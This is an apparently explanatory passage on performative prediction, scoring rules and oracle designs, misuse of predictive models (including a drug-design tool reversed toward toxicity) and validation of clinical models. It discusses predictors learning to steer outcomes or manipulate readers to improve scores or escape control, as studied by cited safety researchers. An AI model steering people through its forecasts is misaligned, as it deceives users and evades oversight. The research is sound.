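There may be no correct forecast if the probability of the outcome doesn't change continuously with the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always occur. Any forecast above 50% is wrong because the infections don't happen, and any other forecast is wrong because they do.

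A continuous reaction can cause the opposite problem, which is that several forecasts are correct and someone has to choose between them.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Suppose the depositors of a small bank read a forecast of the chance that the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 30% or less, few of them withdraw their money and the true chance is 5%. If it is 60% or more, most of them rush to withdraw and the true chance is 97%. Between those two forecasts, the true chance rises linearly from 5% to 97%, so a forecast of 50% makes the true chance about 66%.

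Three announcements are self-consistent:

| Announced chance of failure | True chance after the announcement | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| about 42% | about 42% | 0.68 |
| 97% | 97% | 0.13 |

Log loss is a common way to score forecasts. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who announces a 97% chance that the bank will fail scores 0.03 if it does and 3.5 if it survives. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as their reports can't influence the outcome.

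A forecast of a bank's collapse can affect whether the bank collapses. A predictor that picks the announcement with the lowest expected loss will announce a 97% chance of collapse, and the bank will probably collapse. An announcement of 5% would have been just as accurate, and the bank would probably have survived.

Announcing 97% has the lower loss only because 97% is closer to certainty than 5% is. The calculation includes nothing about whether a collapse is good or bad. If the bank had a 3% chance of failing with calm depositors and a 95% chance with frightened ones, the same predictor would have announced 3% and saved the bank. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the general risk as a push towards a more predictable world, and mentions the extreme case that dead people are more predictable than living ones. That case would require a predictor with far more influence than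 a newspaper forecast has.

### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

The 97% forecast is at least true once people have read it. In other cases, a predictor can improve its expected score with a false forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The only self-consistent forecast is 75%, since 70% plus a fifth of 25 percentage points is 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a lower expected squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though it raises the chance of heads to only 77%. The higher forecast is further from the true chance of heads, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds.

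Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which another forecast scores better. They also show that if we draw smooth reactions at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

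The invented bank is an exception because the true chance of failure doesn't change when the announcement rises from 97% to 98%, so the predictor gains nothing by exaggerating. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the true chance of a bank run follows a curve as the announced forecast changes, and the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under log loss, the predictor scores best by announcing about 97%, which makes the true chance of a run about 94%, so it would both cause the run and overstate its probability.

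The error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose a yes-or-no question is scored by squared error, and raising the announced probability by 10 percentage points moves the true probability by at most 1 point. Oesterheld and colleagues' bound then implies that the best-scoring forecast is at most 5 points from the truth. They also calculated that the best-scoring forecasts for 948 randomly generated situations with five possible outcomes were on average 0.10 from the truth, which for a yes-or-no question would be an error of about 7 points.

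A different scoring rule can reduce the error but has drawbacks. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes, if the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules penalize mistakes at some probabilities enormously more than the same mistakes at others, and no rule achieves this closeness when there are three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

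Even a rule that made every forecast self-consistent would not determine which self-consistent forecast the predictor picks. A designer could add a penalty of 0.1 whenever the bank fails. The expected loss would then be about 0.20 for announcing 5% and 0.23 for announcing 97%, so the predictor would announce 5%. But the penalty would reward the predictor for steering depositors, and the designer would also have to decide how bad every other outcome is. Hudson looks for rules that treat all outcomes alike because it is so hard to specify what people value.

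### Which predictors would choose in this way?

So far the predictor has compared possible announcements by the score each would earn. Ordinary machine learning doesn't directly train a model to do this. It adjusts the model's forecast towards the actual outcome, as if the forecast could not have affected that outcome. If the training data are old records, that assumption is correct, because nobody in those records had read the model's forecasts.

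A developer may keep training the model on new outcomes after people start to read its forecasts. Suppose the published forecast gives the bank a 40% chance of failing, and the developer then retrains the model to forecast the failure rate observed across many similar banks. With repeated retraining, the forecast goes from 40% to 36%, 22% and finally 5%. If it starts at 50%, it goes to 66% and then 97%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining no longer changes it, and prove that retraining reaches such a model if, among other conditions, outcomes don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Retraining can also end in collapse, but only because of the starting forecast, since the process doesn't select the forecast with the best score.

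Some training methods reward a system for the effect its forecasts have on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system which learns by trying different announcements and recording their scores will settle on the one that scores best after people have reacted. Selecting between models can have the same effect. A publisher might run a calm model in some towns and an alarmist one in others, then keep whichever has the lower loss. If people's reactions make the alarmist forecasts more accurate than the calm ones, the publisher will keep the alarmist model, even if neither model represents its own influence.

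Hudson adds two ways steering could arise from what happens inside the model, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A model may learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, even though nobody designed it to. A model trained only on old records may also take its influence into account once it is in use and has information about who reads its answers. The Scientist AI proposal, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), is meant to rule out both with a training condition called consequence-invariance.

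*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two ways for a firm that owns a model to do well at performative prediction. The firm can choose to predict the population better or, if it has enough power over the population, to steer people towards more profitable behaviour.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Many of the proposed remedies are designs for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about it, namely that it is extremely intelligent and would use its answers to escape human control if this earned a higher reward. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

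1. Someone asks a question with a checkable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually people do see it. The oracle then receives no reward, and the operators switch it off before they read the answer.
4. Occasionally the software hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

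The oracle has no advance information about whether anyone will read its answer, and only unread answers can earn a reward. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. Manipulation doesn't increase the reward, because nobody reads the answers that can earn one.

This works only if the automatic scorer is itself safe from manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must also test the treatment when the answer is hidden. And when an answer is hidden, the operators can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

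Heitzig objects that a forecast made on the assumption that nobody will read it describes the wrong situation, since the person who asked for it will read it. Suppose there are already rumours about the bank, and it has a 50% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 50%. Depositors read this, and the true chance rises to 66%.

This objection is decisive if depositors want to know how likely their bank is to fail now that everyone has seen the forecast. It matters less to a health official who wants to know how bad an epidemic would be if nobody gave a warning. She needs a forecast that assumes nobody has read it, because she is deciding whether to intervene.

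### Restricting the oracle to a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, people can read every answer, but the oracle can choose only from a list of answers the designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". An oracle that can send only one word has little chance to persuade anyone to release it. The designers must reward each answer separately, so that the oracle can't gain from a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. For the same reason, they can't simply split a long answer between two oracles.

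The list limits an oracle's answers, but a short answer can still be self-fulfilling. Suppose the bank's depositors react to "it will fail" as they would to an announced 97% chance of failure, and to "it will survive" as they would to an announced 5% chance. The first answer would be right 97% of the time and the second 95%, so an oracle rewarded for being right would predict failure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. A suitable question has the same best answer whether or not people hear it. The user therefore has to know something about how the public will react before asking, and for a bank run, predicting that reaction is much of what makes the forecast hard.

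### Forecasting the result of each action

A forecast affects the world through what people do in response. A decision-maker could ask what will happen after each action she might take, instead of just what will happen. In the pandemic example, the oracle would predict few infections with distancing and many without it. Both predictions stay correct whatever the officials decide. Boeken and colleagues prove that such a forecast has exactly one correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

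That condition can easily fail. A central bank might ask how likely a commercial bank is to fail with and without a deposit guarantee. If depositors also read the forecast and the central bank decides against a guarantee, the forecast can still cause a run.

Even if the condition holds, the forecaster may lie about actions that nobody will take. Hudson repeats an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance. The decision-maker takes whichever looks better and scores the forecaster only on that action, since she never sees the result of the other.

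| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 0.56 |

The forecaster does better by lying about A, because B's result is easier to predict. The forecast for B is accurate, so the decision-maker will never discover the lie from its records. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee correct forecasts in these situations, even for the action taken.

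Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If both are honest, both get zero whichever action the decision-maker takes, so neither gains from steering her towards B. The decision-maker also believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor claims that A has a 20% chance of success and the other truthfully says 50%. She takes A, and the liar has an expected log loss of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the honest predictor. If both lie about A, she takes B and both get zero, but either could have done better by telling the truth.

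In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules that make predictors compete in this way can achieve this. But the proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Real predictors may have different information, and Hudson leaves the theory for that case to future work.

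Boeken and colleagues discuss two alternatives that need only one predictor. The decision-maker can reward it according to how well the result serves her, but then she must put a value on every outcome. Or she can score it only on the estimated loss from its own errors, leaving out the loss that comes from the outcome being hard to predict, so that steering towards easily predicted outcomes brings no reward. Their estimator needs at least two observed results for each action taken, which a hospital treating hundreds of similar patients could supply but a country facing a single banking crisis could not.

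### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that forecasts will influence people, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by what they learn. He is concerned that the oracle can choose between several self-consistent answers. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice.

The simplest version reports a range. If the oracle answers "5% to 40%", readers may act on 10%, or on the upper half of the range. The answer must be the smallest range that contains both the probability when the oracle gives no answer and the true probability after any such reading. Heitzig proves that a smallest range always exists. Suppose the resulting probability changes continuously with the announced one and never falls as the announced one rises, and that announcing a range never leads to a probability outside those its individual values would lead to. The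 oracle can then start with the probability when there is no forecast, calculate the probability that would result from announcing it, then the probability that would result from announcing that, and continue until the numbers settle. The smallest range runs between the first number and the one they settle on.

Suppose the bank has a 40% chance of failing without a forecast. Readers who start from 40% would move to 36%, then 22%, then 5%, so the oracle answers "5% to 40%". Although 97% is also self-consistent, the answer leaves it out because those readers would not end up there. If the chance without a forecast is 50%, the answer is "50% to 97%".

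The oracle has no discretion in either case, but its answer may still do harm. Announcing a range of 50% to 97% would probably frighten depositors, whereas announcing 5% would be correct and would probably save the bank. Heitzig's rule can't favor the 5% forecast because it ignores how good or bad the outcomes are. This is a flaw if an oracle that lets an avoidable collapse happen seems worse than one that picks forecasts for their effects. Oesterheld and colleagues mention both possible aims, an oracle that doesn't consider its influence and one that chooses good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones.

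The rule also requires very precise knowledge of what would happen without a forecast. If that figure is 41%, the rule gives "5% to 41%", and if it is 43%, the rule gives "43% to 97%". The jump is correct because the town really is close to a tipping point, but a small error in the starting figure would reverse the message. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast avoids the jump by giving "5% to 97%" in both cases, but that range is so wide that it gives depositors almost no information.

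Heitzig also lists as an open problem that the oracle must estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, while outcomes can test only the answer it does give.

### From proofs to trained systems

Forecasts do influence real outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that house price estimates by Zillow, an American property website, directly affect sale prices. This doesn't show that Zillow's model produces particular estimates because of their effect. Oesterheld and colleagues' results on steering are proofs and calculations about an ideal predictor that maximises its score, and Heitzig's examples are also calculations. Armstrong and O'Rourke and Hudson did train models, but only in very simple settings.

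Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody read the forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for the ones people read. For a company that would make 6 if its forecast went unread, a fully trained oracle predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8 if people read that forecast. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The design worked as intended, but the experiment also shows the error that Heitzig objects to.

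Hudson's experiment tested whether models learn to steer decisions through their forecasts. A simulated decision-maker used a model's forecasts to choose among eight actions with eight possible outcomes. Hudson trained the model to account for how its forecasts changed the decision. Without competing predictions, the model became very accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions first rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competing predictions, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also removed much of the steering from a model that had already learned it. When the competing predictions differed slightly, competition worked faster than removing the reward for steering.

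This shows that a model can learn to steer when training rewards it, and that competition can prevent this in at least one setting. Hudson built the incentive into the training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training on old records teaches models to steer. The decision-maker was also a fixed formula, as were the investors and consumers in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. Real depositors, by contrast, might learn to distrust a forecaster whose warnings keep coming true.

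## Predictive models as tools for planning harm

A published forecast does harm when people react to it, but someone can also do harm with predictions that nobody else sees, by using them to compare plans. The fraudster did this when he compared three sales messages for Ana and picked the one with the best predicted result, and a computer could compare thousands.

### How a predictor becomes a planner

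To turn a predictor into a planner, a user adds a search procedure, which is a program that proposes options and keeps those with the best predicted results. Suppose a delivery van has ten stops to make, and a model predicts how long the trip will take for any order of stops. The search could work like this:

1. Start with any order and ask the model for its predicted time.
2. Swap two stops and ask for the new time.
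3. Keep the new order if it is faster. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no swap makes the trip faster.

Ten stops have 3,628,800 possible orders, but only 45 swaps are available at each step, so the search can find a good route without checking most of the orders, though it may miss the best one. This requires both the search, which generates candidate routes, and the model, which predicts how long each would take.

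The user also supplies a goal. In the notation used for the nurse's calls, the planner looks for the action a that maximises

E[U(Y) | x, do(a)]

Here U(Y) is how much the user values outcome Y, and E is the average over the outcomes possible under the model. A user who wants the opposite result replaces U with −U and changes nothing else. Suppose a city has to close one of three bridges for repairs, and a traffic model predicts that closing them would cause average delays of 2, 6 and 25 minutes respectively. The city closes the first bridge. Someone who wanted to paralyse the city would block the third, and would depend on the model's accuracy as much as the city does.

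A planner needs a model that predicts the result of each action or the properties of each possible design. The clinic's model takes no action as an input, so a search can vary only which patients to look at. Many scientific models, however, do predict the properties of designs. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes how biological models increasingly let researchers replace trial and error in the laboratory with predictions. This saves a vaccine developer months of work and could also save an attacker work.

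### Why plans look better than they are

A planner tends to pick the options that its model is wrong about. Suppose 100 routes would all take exactly 60 minutes, and the model's prediction errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with about two-thirds of them smaller than 5 minutes. The lowest of the 100 predictions will typically be about 47 minutes, so the planner chooses that route, and the trip takes 60 minutes. With 10,000 such routes, the lowest prediction would be about 41 minutes, and the trip would still take 60. Real routes differ, so a search can find faster ones, but the predicted time for the chosen route is still too low on average.

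Wang and colleagues call this model exploitation in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. They point out that good overall calibration doesn't prevent it, because the model's predictions may still be badly calibrated for the few plans the planner selects. The problem is worst for plans unlike anything in the training data. A developer can tell the planner to avoid plans the model is uncertain about, but the survey cites research in which the models' own uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to help.

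Longer plans add another source of error, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 20-step plan has a 36% chance of being right throughout.

Some errors are harmless. A model that overestimates every route by ten minutes still ranks the routes correctly, but one that omits a closed road may send a van down it. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes, for example, which plan looks safest or which plans look feasible. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it makes such errors.

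They also distinguish three ways in which predictions enter decisions. The van can illustrate each of them and a failure that goes with it:

| Use of the model | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a model | The van's software compares routes before each trip | The search favours routes whose predicted times are too low |
| Learning from imagination | A developer trains driving software on simulated trips | The software keeps the simulator's errors after it stops using the simulator |
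| Evaluation by a model | A simulator ranks several driving programs before release | The simulator and a program have the same blind spot, so a dangerous program passes |

In the first case, correcting the model fixes future plans. In the second, the developer also has to retrain the driving software, and in the third, someone has to test the software again with an independent simulator or on real roads.

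A planner can fail even when its predictions are perfect, because its goal may leave out a hazard, such as children crossing near a school. It can also choose a good plan and carry it out too late. Wang and colleagues therefore trace each failure to the first step that went wrong, which requires careful records. If a safety driver brakes but the log records that the van followed its software's plan to keep going, a model trained on that log learns that driving on would have been safe.

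Attackers can cause such failures deliberately by corrupting someone else's model. In one attack the survey describes, researchers added a rider to the opening scene of training videos but not to the footage that followed. The model learned to omit a rider who was in plain view from its forecast.

### A drug company reverses its goal

Drug companies use models to predict which molecules will be toxic so they can avoid them. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to explain how people might misuse such software. The company's scientists changed their molecule-design system to select for predicted toxicity instead of against it. In less than six hours, the system produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical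 weapons and many new molecules. The scientists presented the result in 2021 and published it in 2022.

The scientists did not make or test any of the molecules, or study how anyone would produce or deliver a weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, concludes that the scientists showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool, but not that the new molecules are toxic. According to the review, the danger lies in the redirection, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic.

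That is only partly convincing. If hardly any of the candidates were really toxic, redirecting the software would be easy but not very useful. The known weapons among the results suggest that the search was moving toward toxic molecules, but they are much weaker evidence that the new molecules are toxic. The model is also most likely to have overestimated the toxicity of the molecules with the most extreme predictions.

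Critics doubted that the list would bring anyone much closer to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software without evidence that it makes weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that a tool that generates so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

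Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, cite another objection, from Marc-Michael Blum, that an attacker would find it easier to use an older chemical weapon, which chemists already know how to make, than to develop a new one. They add that a new molecule used as a weapon would still be a chemical weapon and therefore still banned under international law. Three of the four work at the Swiss laboratory that co-organised the conference, and one had co-written the company's paper, so they are not hostile to the demonstration. They call the result a wake-up call, but they also recall earlier fears, so far unrealised, that 3D printing would let people make weapons equipment without passing export controls.

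Blum's point is strongest for an attacker with little expertise, who has good reason to copy what already works. It is weaker for a government with its own laboratories, which might want a new weapon and could test candidates.

### How dangerous are biological prediction tools?

Biological models raise the same problem, and a pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports on an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

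RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "Red", meaning of high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning in need of case-by-case assessment. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biological requests, the index covers what a tool can do, how someone could misuse it, how easy it is to obtain and how mature the technology is.

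The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These figures match RAND's 13 tools out of 57, so the second percentage, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats, seems to be based on eight of those 13 tools. Even one tool could matter if it were dangerous enough, but a percentage based on so few could be very different for next year's tools. The international report also cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

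These ratings apply to tools rather than to attacks. AI systems can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, according to controlled studies and new benchmarks cited in the same report, which adds that larger studies are needed to confirm this. The October 2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested".

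Experts disagree about how close the danger is. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that general AI models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), RAND's Steph Guerra said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although capabilities were advancing very quickly. *BioTIER* points to a gap between how well models do in tests and what people can do in a laboratory, but also finds reason to think that AI gives some help.

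These positions are partly about different kinds of tools. A language model that explains known methods could help a beginner, while a design tool could help an expert do something new. An attacker might use both, but we can't judge how dangerous one is from evidence about the other.

### Planning for crowds

A stadium's managers can simulate an evacuation to find out which exits would become dangerously crowded. Someone who wanted to cause a crush could run the same simulation to find the same exits. Running it first gives the managers an advantage only if they act on the results, such as by widening an exit or sending stewards there, so that the attacker's predictions are out of date.

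Simulated populations have similar uses. A health ministry could test hundreds of announcements on simulated citizens before choosing one, and a propagandist could do the same with rumours. Both would inherit the simulation's errors, which averaged 12 percentage points in Pew's synthetic polls, and would tend to choose messages whose effect the simulation overestimates. But the propagandist can try several rumours on real people and drop those that fail, while a ministry that makes one announcement after another soon loses the public's trust.

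### Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

Military planners also compare courses of action, and language models may soon help to write or assess them. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested what eight such models would recommend. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI.

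Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and other experts reviewed them. Each scenario describes a situation and asks the model to recommend one of a fixed set of options to a government. In the escalation scenarios there are five:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The researchers put different real countries in the government's role and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts. Every model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for 380,560 responses.

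| Subject | Scenarios | Main result | Prompts where all five answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation in a crisis | 76 | Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses | 43% |
| Cooperation on arms control | 25 | Models declined to cooperate in 41% to 72% of responses | 65% |
| Stopping another country's nuclear programme | 25 | Every model mostly chose a middle level of intervention | 63% |
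| Building nuclear weapons | 25 | Models chose not to in at least 99% of responses | 99% |

Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation responses, and Claude never chose it. But Claude declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models, so restraint in a crisis did not always go with cooperation elsewhere. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

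The country a model advised affected its choices more than the added sentences did. On average, the models made nuclear choices 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% of the time when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes took these into account. The sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

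The most worrying result for decision support may be that identical runs produced different recommendations. On 24% of the escalation prompts, on average, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who already favoured a nuclear threat could repeat the prompt until the model recommended one, then show her colleagues only that answer.

The models' effect on a real decision is harder to judge. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human experts to compare with, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise. The fixed options also distort some results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Much of the apparent refusal to cooperate may therefore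 come from having to choose between a plain yes and a plain no.

The benchmark also records the models' choices, not their predictions. An official would need to know whether a model recommended a nuclear threat because it expected the other side to back down or because it gave too little weight to what would happen if the other side didn't. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Payne in which language models led the opposing countries, and a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. That result is a reason to distrust the recommended threats, but governments may respond to threats differently than models do.

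Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Researchers could test how much a model's advice affects such decisions by giving the same crisis to groups of officials with and without the model and comparing what they decide. Jensen and colleagues leave studies of people working with models to future research. Their results apply only to the versions they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to questions in English.

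### Is a system safe if it only predicts?

A system that only makes predictions may still be dangerous, even though a traffic model cannot itself block a bridge and a toxicity model cannot itself poison anyone. Taking away an AI system's ability to act removes some of the danger if the worry is that it will pursue its own goals, but an oracle can still influence people through its answers.

But a user can supply everything the system lacks. The search for a delivery route takes four short steps, and the drug company already had a search procedure in its design software, so it only had to change the goal. Some users may not need to write a search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scientific AI agents that can already design experiments and analyse data, and such an agent might also be able to propose options and run a predictor on each one. So even if the system is harmless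 when nobody is using it, a user may still be able to plan harm with it.

A predictive model is not enough on its own to carry out an attack. The user needs enough access to query the model about many options, and its owner may be able to limit that access. The user also needs the materials and skill to carry out the plan, and either reliable predictions or some way to test them.

How much these limits help depends on the kind of harm. They hardly restrain fraudsters, whose messages cost almost nothing and take little skill to write, and who soon learn from the replies which predictions were wrong. The limits matter much more for a chemical or biological attack, because the attacker needs materials and a laboratory as well as a list of promising designs. Errors in the predictions also hurt such an attacker more than they hurt a drug company, which expects most of its candidates to fail and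 has staff to find out which ones work. Someone working in secret can test very few. A government weapons programme has far more materials, laboratory space and staff, and a good model could save it a lot of laboratory time.

Skill may be the limit that AI weakens most. The October 2025 update to the international report warns that some of the specialised knowledge and laboratory skills whose scarcity has held back weapons development may spread as AI automates parts of research. Better models will also reduce prediction errors. Neither change gives an attacker materials, so controls on materials will matter more if the other two limits weaken.

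## What should be shown before a predictive system is used

Shortages of materials and skill can hold back an attacker, but they don't protect patients whose own hospital relies on a bad model. The first of the four gates is meant to protect these patients. It says that developers should show that a system works before anyone relies on it. "Works" can mean several things, each needing its own evidence. For the clinic's model, it covers at least six claims.

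| Claim | Test | How a model can pass and still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| It fits its data | Compare its predictions with what happened to patients left out of training | The records hide the effect of past treatment, as they did for pneumonia patients with asthma |
| It works in new places and later years | Run it at another clinic, or on next year's patients, without showing staff the results | It ranks patients well there too, but the old cut-off flags half of them and staff start to ignore the flags |
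| It measures what its label says | Phone a sample of patients recorded as having stopped, and ask them | They did stop, but some had severe side effects, and the nurse talks them into coming back |
| Decisions improve when staff use it | Assign patients or clinics at random to care with or without it | The average patient benefits while one group does worse |
| The benefit lasts | Keep comparing patients with similar ones whose care doesn't depend on the model | Nurses find time for the calls by neglecting patients whom the model never scores |
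| It has withstood likely misuse | Ask testers to play the insurer and the fraudster | A real fraudster thinks of something that the testers didn't |

### A sepsis model that did badly in outside tests

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes medical records software, released a model to predict sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

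Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, and it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the alerts were right, and doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183, or 7%, whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

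A good result at one hospital can't show how well a model will perform on another hospital's patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first model gave AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Wong also led a test of Epic's second version, released in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names three likely faults in the first version. It used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Its developers compared its predictions with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. It also transferred poorly between hospitals. For the second version, Epic changed the type of model, addressed the problems with its method, and let each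 hospital adjust the model to its own past patients.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. At each health system, they set the cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, from worst to best health system | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

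Version 2 did better at every site, and this time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. But the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more cases.

The figures also look better for whole visits than for single alerts. The model gives every patient a new score every 15 minutes, and a visit counts as a success if any score passes the cut-off before sepsis begins. A doctor who responds to one high score wants to know whether the patient is about to become septic, but only 2% to 4% of high scores came within four hours before sepsis. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 of them to find one such case. Hospitals can reduce this checking by silencing repeat alerts for some hours.

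Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using those early scores. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all cases.

Version 2 therefore has good evidence for the first two claims, as long as each hospital sets its own cut-off. Its correct alerts typically came between one and seven hours before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. But the study didn't test whether doctors who received alerts treated patients sooner, or whether more patients survived. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

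### Accurate warnings about school dropouts

Wisconsin's dropout warning system ranked pupils well by risk, but it's still unclear whether it helped them. From 2012, the state's education department used more than 40 facts, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate every middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It then labelled each pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high.

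*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade risk labels of about 215,000 pupils with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, a little below an early estimate of 0.86. Some decline is hard to avoid because the department must wait years to see who graduates, so the model it used in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

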